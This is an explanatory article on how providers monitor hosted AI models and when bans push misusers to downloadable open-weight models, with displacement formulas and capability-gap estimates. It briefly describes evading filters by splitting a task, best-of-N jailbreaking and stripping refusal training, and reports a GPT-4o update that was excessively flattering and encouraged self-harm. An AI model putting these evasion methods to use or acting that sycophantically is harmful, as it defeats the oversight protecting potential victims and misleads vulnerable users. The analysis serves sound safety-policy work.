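# When monitoring of hosted AI models prevents misuse and when it moves attackers to local models

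## What can the provider of a hosted model do that the maker of a downloadable one cannot?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the weights private and let people send requests to its servers through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software exchange data with the developer's. Or the developer can publish the weights as files that anyone can download, copy, modify and run.

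A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, so it can look for fraud, hacking and other misuse and cut off the customers responsible. The maker of a downloadable model cannot do this because people who run copies on their own computers don't send it their requests. The amount of harm that monitoring prevents is hard to estimate, since a fraudster whom one company turns away may switch to a downloaded model, usually a weaker one, that no company monitors.

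A hosted model can be reached only through servers run by a provider, who can see requests and end access. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only if it is hosted. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Most open-weight models are not strictly open source, because their developers publish neither the training code nor the data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). A local model is an open-weight model running on hardware that the user owns or rents, with no model provider observing its use.

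Many users of open-weight models lack suitable hardware and pay a third company to run the model for them, an arrangement that falls between a closed model and a local one. According to Together AI's *Privacy and security*, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models Together runs in North American data centers, receives none of the requests. Together itself stores prompts and answers by default to improve its products, but a customer's administrator can turn storage off, and the company adds no restrictions of its own to the published model. Under Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention* policy, that host keeps only metadata for open models, such as the length of a request, unless the customer opts in to storing prompts or outputs. However, one of its interfaces stores conversations for up to 30 days by default. Hosts like these could choose to monitor their customers, but they would have to examine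 the prompts, not just store them.

### How API monitoring works

API monitoring means the automated checks, account investigations and bans that a provider applies to use of its hosted models. It starts with classifiers, programs that score each request and answer for signs of prohibited use and can block either one. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective at reducing misuse, but note that they require extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. Users can evade the filters by splitting up a task. In an example from their report, a user asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch, and in another which wires inside it have to touch. A filter that looks at one exchange at a time would block neither question.

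To catch misuse that no single request reveals, a provider has to keep records and compare them. By default, OpenAI logs prompts, responses and classifier results from its API for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force from June 2026, explains why such records are useful. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and the attempt is obvious only to someone who sees the whole series. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests.

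Some business customers have long had agreements that the provider will keep no data after it answers a request. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that existing safety systems evaluated each of these customers' interactions separately. Anthropic first responded by requiring 30 days of data storage for use of its strongest models. It then announced, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a version in which customers can hold the stored data themselves while automated systems search it for patterns and send alerts to the customer's own staff. OpenAI's equivalent sends OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, which it can act on. Pattern review is therefore fairly new for large corporate accounts, where it matters partly because thieves steal their credentials.

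Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company investigates misuse after detection. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the account's activity to learn what its owner was doing and how, and try to identify the owner where the evidence allows. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, and shares some of them with governments and other companies.

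*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet. Its members used the model to write and translate messages to victims, run fake dating profiles, and forge documents such as passports and legal notices. They also used it for office work, including internal announcements and records of employees' debts. OpenAI began to investigate after a tip from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts, passed on identifying details to industry partners and authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the same people to return. It is not surprising that the tip came from a messaging company, which is closer to where the fraud happens, since a request to translate a friendly message looks much the same whether it comes from a scammer or an expatriate.

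As a last resort, the provider can change or withdraw the model. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate what a provider can do because it controls the servers. Governments can also cut off access to a hosted model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds and lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

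### What disappears once the weights are public

Nearly everything that only the provider of a hosted model can do depends on controlling users' access to the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans as measures that require this control and that nobody can apply universally after the weights are released. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worth doing, but users can leave it switched off. A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

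Release is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to. The websites that distribute weights can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined one needs only a single surviving copy. Users can also pass copies directly to one another.

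The developer of a downloadable model has a few weaker tools. Developers often require people to give contact details and accept a use policy before downloading. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual images made without consent and images of child abuse, observes that such forms can record who obtained a model but cannot enforce how it is used. The paper also discusses watermarks, faint signals in an image that identify the model that made it. These let a developer track some of the harmful material in circulation, but not what people make in private. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that a dedicated third-party host, unlike a general cloud service that rents out computers for any purpose, knows which models it is running, so the developer might arrange with the host for some monitoring.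 They say monitoring is hardest on a user's own machine. An arrangement with a host would cover only that host's customers, who can switch to another host or download the same weights.

Closed models are still not safe, because the provider may use its control over access late or badly. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's AI API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a hosted model). The criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations.

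### What a ban achieves

Suppose a provider closes the account of one of the Poipet scammers. The scammer may give up, or go back to writing messages by hand with an ordinary translation program. The scammer may also open a new account, either with the same company under a false name or with a different provider, or download an open-weight model and run it on a rented machine. A substitute is whatever a blocked user turns to instead, and displacement is continuing the misuse with a substitute.

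How much fraud the ban prevents depends on what the scammer does next. If the scammer gives up, the ban prevents all the fraud that would have followed. If the scammer switches within a day to a local model that writes the messages equally well, the ban prevents only about a day's worth, and the provider can no longer see what the scammer is doing. If the substitute works less well, the benefit depends on the capability gap, the difference between what the best hosted models and the best available substitute can do for that particular job. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but that lag may do little to protect victims if the job is as simple as translating affectionate messages.

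The effect of removing an attacker's access also depends on how much the model was contributing. Anthropic's threat investigators use "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. A scam compound with hundreds of workers was operating before it had a chatbot, so removing the chatbot takes away only the uplift and leaves the rest of the business in place.

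The most visible statistic about monitoring, the number of accounts banned, is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total includes bans for breaching the terms of service or the rules on which countries the company serves, so it covers much besides attempted crime. Some bans were also mistakes. In the same half-year, users filed about 398,000 appeals and the company upheld about 42,000. Anthropic's detailed study of malicious hacking covered only 832 accounts, banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The study was limited to cases with enough evidence for a thorough assessment, so 832 is not the total number of hackers, but it suggests that the overall number of bans is a poor measure of any particular harm.

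Even a perfectly sorted count of bans would be misleading. A network of fifty accounts adds fifty bans to the count, even though it is one operation. A person who comes back after every ban raises the total each time, so a provider that is bad at keeping people out can report more bans than one that is good at it. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), includes a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption. In the next edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the company writes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, in which case a ban removes only one of their tools. The count also misses people deterred by the prospect of detection, and in that respect it understates how much misuse monitoring prevents.

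The damage is hard to observe. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. It also found mentions of individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but it could not verify these and does not know the total losses. Estimating the harm prevented would require that total and a figure for what the same people did after the ban, when OpenAI could no longer see them.

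### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. Their procedure for assessing it has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people likely to carry it out, establishes how much of that harm already occurs, and examines the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions.

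A model can write thousands of phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Criminals sent such emails long before these models existed, and the filters in email services can catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them. If the filters work as well as before, the marginal risk is small. Photoshop could already produce sexual images of real people without their consent, but open image models let people who lack Photoshop skills make such images of a specific person. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk there, with documented victims. In February 2024, they rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. AISI has since recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen in two closed models from April 2026, so the risk that an open-weight successor would add cannot be inferred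 from the 2024 rating.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they judged the analysis incomplete in six of them. Those six studies had not established what open models added to the dangers they described, though the dangers may still be real. The framework alone cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it includes no way to weigh risks against benefits.

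Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without examining how good its safeguards are. If a provider's monitoring catches almost nobody, publishing an equally capable open-weight model adds little risk, because attackers could already use the hosted one. The better the monitoring, the more risk publication adds. But even good monitoring prevents less harm once attackers can download an equally capable model.

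Bengio and colleagues also note that each new open-weight model may be only slightly more dangerous than the one before it, so every release looks acceptable compared with its predecessor even though together the releases greatly increase risk. Any comparison of risk therefore has to state its baseline. A ban that seems to prevent a great deal of fraud compared with a world without AI may prevent very little given the models that the fraudster could have downloaded that week.

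## How does the capability gap set the value of monitoring?

Researchers disagree about how much a provider achieves by controlling access to its models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that publishing weights tends to be riskier than offering a model through an API, partly because people with enough expertise and computing power can train the model further for harmful uses. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls "fall apart" once models become widely available, so restricting any one service does little to prevent misuse overall.

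These views conflict less than they seem to. Seger and colleagues were concerned about models more capable than any that existed in 2023, and an attacker who loses access to a model far ahead of the rest has no good replacement. The 2026 paper assumes that good replacements are already available. One formula can cover both situations.

### The harm that bans prevent

The formula in this section is this reference's own illustration, and its dollar figures are imaginary. Suppose N attackers use a hosted model, which gives each of them an uplift of U, measured in dollars of extra damage. Without monitoring, the extra damage is N × U. Monitoring stops a share d of the attackers, and for simplicity we assume it does so before they cause any harm. If those attackers all continued without AI, monitoring would prevent N × d × U in damage.

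Some of them will carry on with a substitute. Let s be the share of stopped attackers who do so, and let g be the share of the uplift that the substitute fails to supply. So g is the capability gap expressed as lost harm, where other measures use test scores or months. An attacker who switches still does (1 − g) × U of extra damage, and the switchers together bring back N × d × s × (1 − g) × U. Subtracting that from N × d × U gives:

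Harm prevented = N × d × U × [1 − s(1 − g)]

The product s(1 − g) is the share of the blocked harm that comes back. Criminologists who study displacement likewise subtract the crime that moves elsewhere from the crime prevented. *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives an example in which an area has 100 fewer crimes after a police operation and a comparison area has 50 more, a net reduction of 50. The guide calls displacement "benign" when the relocated crime does less harm than the original and "malign" when it makes matters worse. Malign displacement corresponds to a negative g, which is possible if the substitute suits the attacker better than the hosted model did, for instance because someone has removed its training to refuse.

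If a monitoring system stops half of 100 attackers, and the uplift is $100,000 per attacker, monitoring could prevent at most $5 million of harm.

| | Large gap (g = 0.9) | Small gap (g = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most blocked attackers switch (s = 0.8) | $4.6 million | $1.4 million |
| Few blocked attackers switch (s = 0.2) | $4.9 million | $4.1 million |

In the top row, 40 of the 50 blocked attackers switch to local models. Together they do $400,000 of extra damage if the gap is large ($10,000 each) and $3.6 million if it is small ($90,000 each). In the bottom row only ten attackers switch, so even with a small gap they do just $900,000 of extra damage. A small gap therefore removes most of the value of monitoring only where attackers switch readily. The progress of open-weight models alone does not show that bans have stopped working, because the effect also depends on s, and studies of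 ordinary crime usually find that displacement is partial.

Companies sometimes leave out s when they assess their own models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies increasingly measure marginal risk against a baseline such as having no AI model at all, and that some have begun to use their competitors' models as the baseline. With a gap of 0.1, a hosted model adds $100,000 of harm per attacker on the no-AI baseline and $10,000 on the competitor baseline. The lower figure is right only for attackers who would otherwise have used the competitor's model. For the rest, the company's model adds the full $100,000.

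U is hard to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk from hacking into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. For each of nine kinds of attack, it compares the risk with AI to a baseline of little or no AI use, and it estimates that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven. None of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the increase.

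A substitute can fall short on any of the four, which affects g. A local model might write fraudulent emails as well as a hosted one but more slowly, which would reduce the number of attempts without changing the success rate. For one of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also asked nine security experts the questions. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Anyone who put real numbers into the formula would have the same problem, and would also have to estimate s.

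### Intelligence and the cost to legitimate users

Monitoring also produces information and burdens honest customers, so its net value is:

Harm prevented + value of intelligence − cost to legitimate users

The intelligence is what the provider learns from the misuse it observes, such as the identifying details OpenAI passed on in the Cambodian scam case. It has some value even if every blocked attacker moves to an equally good substitute, because investigators may already know who the attackers are and how they work.

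The harms of monitoring include refused requests, wrongly closed accounts and the loss of privacy when a provider stores prompts. Kapoor and colleagues explain that some of these harms are hard to avoid because legitimate and malicious requests may look the same. For example, defenders also use hosted models to search for software flaws, in order to fix them. A single "safety" score would hide the trade-off between deterring misuse and hindering legitimate work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic analysis of whether to release a model's weights, recommends measuring these two effects of a safeguard separately.

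The capability gap affects how strict a provider should be. In the example, raising d by one percentage point stops one more attacker. If most blocked attackers switch, that prevents $92,000 of harm when the gap is large and $28,000 when it is small. If the stricter filter costs honest users $50,000, it is worth having when the gap is large, but when the gap is small it is worth having only if the extra intelligence is worth at least $22,000. As substitutes improve, a provider that looks only at its detection rate could keep tightening its filters even when doing so does more harm than good.

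### Attackers who leave before anyone blocks them

So far the attackers have used the hosted model until the provider stopped them, but they may also choose between hosted and local models in advance. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, treat offending as the outcome of decisions. They use the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features of a crime that shape who commits it, such as its rewards, risks and required skills. On this view, displacement is also a choice, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* states that offenders move to a new crime only when the reward is worth the risk and effort.

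An attacker who reasons this way stays on the hosted model while:

(1 − d) × B_hosted − d × penalty > B_local − set-up cost

B_hosted and B_local are the attacker's gains from doing the same job with the hosted model and with the local model, and d is now the attacker's own chance of being stopped. The penalty is the harm a ban does to the attacker, including lost credit, the trouble of opening another account and the risk that the provider will give the attacker's name to the police. The set-up cost covers buying hardware, getting the local model to run and removing its refusals.

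Suppose the hosted model is worth 100 to the attacker, the local model is worth 40, the penalty is 20 and the set-up cost is 10. The local model then yields 30 whatever the provider does. The hosted model yields 100 with no monitoring, 40 when the detection probability d is 0.5, and 28 when d is 0.6. The attacker leaves once d passes about 0.58. If a better open-weight model raises the local benefit to 80, the local option yields 70 and the attacker leaves once d passes 0.25, so the attacker may leave even if the provider's monitoring hasn't changed.

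For a beginner, the set-up cost might be 50, so running the first, weaker local model would leave them 10 worse off than doing nothing. The beginner stays with the hosted model until d passes about 0.83, then gives up on AI altogether. Two people with the same criminal aim can therefore respond to the same monitoring in opposite ways because only one of them knows how to run a model.

The inequality assumes that a ban ends the job. Many attackers could try the hosted model first and download another if they get caught, which makes them more willing to take the risk. With the original numbers, an attacker who can fall back on the local model goes straight to it only when d exceeds about 0.78, or 0.60 if the local benefit is 80.

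Monitoring can prevent more harm when attackers leave early for a local model than when they stay and risk a ban. Suppose that harm is proportional to the attacker's gain, and that the local model gives a benefit of 80 against the hosted model's 100, a gap of 0.2. Suppose also that there are 100 attackers with an uplift of $100,000 each, all of whom would fall back on the local model after a ban. When d is just under 0.60, the provider bans almost 60 of them, each of whom loses a fifth of the uplift, so monitoring prevents almost $1.2 million of harm. When d passes 0.60, all 100 go straight to the local model and lose a fifth of their uplift. The harm prevented rises to $2 million, and the number of bans falls to zero. However, the provider loses intelligence, since it no longer sees any of the attackers.

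Real attackers don't know d and have to guess it from their own bans and what other people tell them. They may guess too high. The policing guide describes offenders who overestimate how far a crackdown reaches, so crime also falls in areas the police never targeted. Reports of arrests and bans could likewise scare people away from misusing hosted models, even if the filters would have missed them. But an attacker who has worked undisturbed for a year may well guess too low.

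Attackers may also prefer a substitute that is neither local nor much worse. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, another guide for police, advises anticipating displacement by asking which change would be easiest for the offender. When New York's narcotics teams moved into several neighborhoods in the early 1990s, dealers shifted their sales from the curb to the foyers of apartment buildings. For a blocked fraudster, the easiest change may be to open a new account or use another company's hosted model. If a rival's model is just as capable and poorly monitored, the capability gap g is close to 0 however far behind the open-weight models are. One provider cannot prevent this switch alone, however strict its own monitoring is.

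### Why the gap depends on the task

The value of g for a pair of models depends on what the attacker needs a model to do. It is near 0 if a local model can already do the task well enough, and near 1 if only the hosted model can. If neither can, the hosted model provides no uplift for that task, so U is 0 and g makes no difference.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how these situations follow one another over time. They distinguish a model's performance, such as its accuracy at predicting text, from its capabilities, which are the real-world problems it can solve. Performance rises continuously, but a capability may appear only once performance passes some threshold. Training a model to a given level also gets cheaper each year, so the biggest spenders cross the threshold first, followed by smaller developers and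 eventually individuals. By the time individuals cross it, the leaders have moved on to other capabilities.

For a particular kind of misuse, monitoring is therefore most valuable after the best hosted model can do the task and before an open-weight model can. Before that period there is nothing to prevent, and after it blocked attackers can recover most of their uplift by using the open-weight model. It takes a separate calculation to estimate how much harm a delay of several months prevents.

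The leaders' continued progress helps only on tasks where performance can still improve. Pilz and colleagues call the limit a performance ceiling and give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had almost no room to improve since. A scammer's translations may also reach a ceiling once they read naturally to the victim. For such tasks, g falls towards 0 and stays there, even if open-weight models later fall further behind closed ones.

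In a contest, a small lead can matter a lot. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading, where being slightly faster lets one trader profit at another's expense. Some hacking may work the same way. An attacker whose model finds a flaw shortly after the owner has repaired it gains nothing, even if the model is nearly as good as the best one. So g can be large even when the difference in test scores is small.

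Tests of hacking ability show that the capability gap can depend on what the attacker wants to do. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running any code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. For an attacker who needs that outcome, g was close to 1. Yet Kimi K3 scored 32% overall because the test gave credit for earlier stages, such as making the program crash. An attacker who wanted only a crash might have lost much less by switching.

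The same two institutes ran Kimi K3 through a simulated break-in to a company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. That suggests a gap of about 0.85 for a single attempt. But if attempts were independent and failures had no consequences, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time with Kimi K3 and almost certainly with either closed model, so the gap would shrink to about 0.35. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real company, early failures could alert the victim and end the attack, which would increase the more reliable model's advantage again.

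These comparisons probably overstate the gap for an ordinary customer in another respect. To measure the most that the American models could do, the evaluators switched off their outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The value of g depends on what an attacker can actually get from each model. If the hosted model refuses half of the requests, a weaker model that attempts all of them may be a better substitute than a test without safeguards suggests.

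### Why average scores can mislead

Suppose a hosted model solves 90 tasks on a test of 100, and a local model solves 80 of those 90. For an attacker whose job depends on one of the 80 tasks both models can do, g is 0, and for an attacker who needs one of the ten that only the hosted model can do, g is 1. The ten-point difference in scores describes neither attacker and doesn't show which of them does more damage.

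The average lag can also mislead, because the lag differs between abilities. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. Anyone using the overall figure to judge the value of monitoring hackers would have overestimated the provider's lead by two months. Even within hacking, AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short, specialized tasks and up to seven months behind on long intrusions.

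A crime is also usually a series of tasks, and the substitute may manage only some of them. Commey says that a model may replace another for finding flaws in software but not for breaking into a network unaided. His analysis treats any substitute as fully adequate once the attacker has it, and he says that partial or task-specific substitutes would need a more complicated treatment. The g in the formula allows for them crudely by reducing the whole series to one number, which will be wrong if the attacker can do the missing step by hand.

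An attacker can also use a weak model and a strong one together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes models used this way as complementary resources.

### Who switches

The attackers best able to do by hand what a local model can't are also the most likely to switch to one, because they have a smaller gap to overcome and can set up the local model more easily. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the expertise needed to run and retrain the largest open-weight models concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) likewise observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the concern.

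Studies of ordinary crime support this, though burglary and shoplifting are very different from running an AI model. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that career criminals are more likely than opportunists to continue after the police block one kind of crime, because they are more motivated. They are also more willing to learn new skills. A casual shoplifter whose local store improves its security is unlikely to travel to a distant one. By analogy, s should be high for a professional extortion group and low for someone who impulsively asked a chatbot for help with a fraud.

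If the people who switch also do most of the damage, using an average value of s greatly overstates the harm that monitoring prevents. Suppose the 100 attackers in the earlier example, half of whom the provider stops, face a gap of 0.1. Ninety are opportunists with an uplift of $20,000 each, and a tenth of them switch when blocked. Ten are professionals with an uplift of $820,000 each, and nine-tenths of them switch. The average uplift is still $100,000, and the average s is only 0.18. With those averages, the formula gives about $4.2 million of prevented harm. Calculating the two groups separately gives about $0.8 million for each, or $1.6 million in all. If the professionals also avoid detection better, and the provider stops only a fifth of them, the total falls to about $1.1 million.

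Professionals may not gain the most from AI. Murray and colleagues found that AI helped low-level attackers more in some of their nine scenarios and high-level attackers more in others. A skilled hacker may need the model less, which would make U smaller. If opportunists had the larger uplift, the average would be too pessimistic instead, because bans would work best on the people AI had helped most.

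The difference in skill may not last either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that once somebody has removed a model's safeguards, that person can pass the altered copy to many users. Those users still have to find a machine that can run it, but they don't need to know how to alter it. Cheaper hardware and simpler software would lower the set-up cost further. In the example with two groups, if the opportunists came to switch as readily as the professionals, the harm prevented would fall from $1.6 million to $950,000 with no change in the capability gap.

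## How far do open-weight models trail hosted ones in general ability?

An attacker who switches to the best open-weight model gets roughly the abilities that the best closed models had some months earlier. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days on one common scale. Other measurements from 2026 range from about two months to ten. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tests and in the rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

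### How to compute a lag

The lag at an open-weight model's release is the time since the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights became public on November 4, 2026, it was on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days.

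The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, so it is at its lowest on release day. Suppose a stronger open-weight model arrives every three months and is always two months behind when it does. The lag then climbs from two months to five before each drop. Someone whose account a provider closes on a random day therefore faces an average lag of three and a half months, not the two months reported at release.

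A new closed model, however, doesn't change the lag. On December 3 the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. If Fable 5.2 had scored 500, the lag would still have been 93 days, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached 337. The lag gives the age of the closed models that open-weight developers have now matched, but nobody can yet know how long those developers will take to match Fable 5.2.

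All this requires a scale on which a model from 2024 and one from 2026 both have a score, although they rarely took the same tests. Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate from item response theory, a method that comes from exams for people. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out a simple version. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

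1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together, using results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A model that did well on hard tasks gets a higher ability estimate than one that did equally well on easy tasks. The research institute Epoch AI does something similar for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly in a straight line with its ability.

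### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it published a much lower average, 3.5 months, and put the 90% confidence interval between 1.1 and 5.3. The new average went back to January 2023 and covered much of the same period as the old estimate, so a good part of the drop must come from the change in method rather than from open-weight developers catching up. Epoch now counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. Under this rule, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 matched OpenAI's GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126.

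That example also shows that the lag can differ a lot from the average. On Epoch's index, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its release.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch described the lag as slightly larger than before, but four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, so I would not give the increase much weight.

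The rule for ties matters more. Epoch refitted its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them. A closed model that came out ahead in 94 of 100 resamples would count as matched. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months. Both rules are valid, but Epoch's measures the time until the data no longer rule out a tie, while the stricter one measures the time until the open-weight model is probably as good.

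*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the release-day method to Artificial Analysis scores as of June 17, 2026. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 had outscored every earlier open-weight model. The lag was longest, at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and shortest, at 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months. The values for 2023 are noisy because the series scores old models on a recent version of the index, which is full of tests that were far too hard for them.

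The lag shrinks more steadily when it is measured by era. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and choose new benchmarks for each, because developers eventually master any given set. They measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era, and conclude that this time halves with each era. In the second era, that of models trained to reason at length before answering, open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the third, that of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Three eras are too few to establish a trend with much confidence, and the result depends on which model is chosen as the start of each. Closed developers have also released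 better models by the time an open-weight model matches the first one, a pattern the newsletter Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up".

Among the releases Raschka lists, the lag behind hosted models shows no steady trend. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1, 2026. An attacker can download the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro just as easily, so its shorter lag is the relevant one for misuse.

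### Why private tests show a larger gap

Estimates of the lag can differ widely even for a single model, as they did for GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released two months earlier, and Opus 4.8. The series based on Artificial Analysis scores matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old, and CAISI matched it overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

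CAISI's individual results help explain the disagreement. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model with some of the highest scores in the assessment. A point is harder to gain near 100 than near 50, so the last column compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures).

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's odds relative to GLM-5.2's |
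|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.2 times |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | Yes | 74.5 | 83.0 | 1.7 times |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 | 2.8 times |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 80.1 | 5.6 times |

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 are about equal on GPQA Diamond, since the 1.5-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on either score. On PortBench, Mythos Preview passed nearly twice as many of the hidden checks as GLM-5.2. Someone who saw only the GPQA Diamond scores would think that a blocked user could switch to GLM-5.2 without losing any capability.

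Part of the explanation is that GPQA Diamond has become too easy to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis dropped it from its main index in September 2026 for that reason. But the odds in the table partly account for this, and the gap on PortBench is still twice the gap on SWE-Bench Verified, another programming test. The most likely remaining cause is contamination. Developers train on internet text, which includes the questions and sometimes the answers from public tests, and they can write practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark. As a result, a model's score rises by more than its ability. Nobody outside CAISI has the PortBench tasks, so no developer could practice on them.

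However, the closed models' scores also differ more on PortBench. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87.1 to 81.0, but lost to it on PortBench, 60.7 to 78.0. Models evidently differ in how well they do this kind of work, whether or not their weights are public, so GLM-5.2's deficit should not be attributed entirely to contamination.

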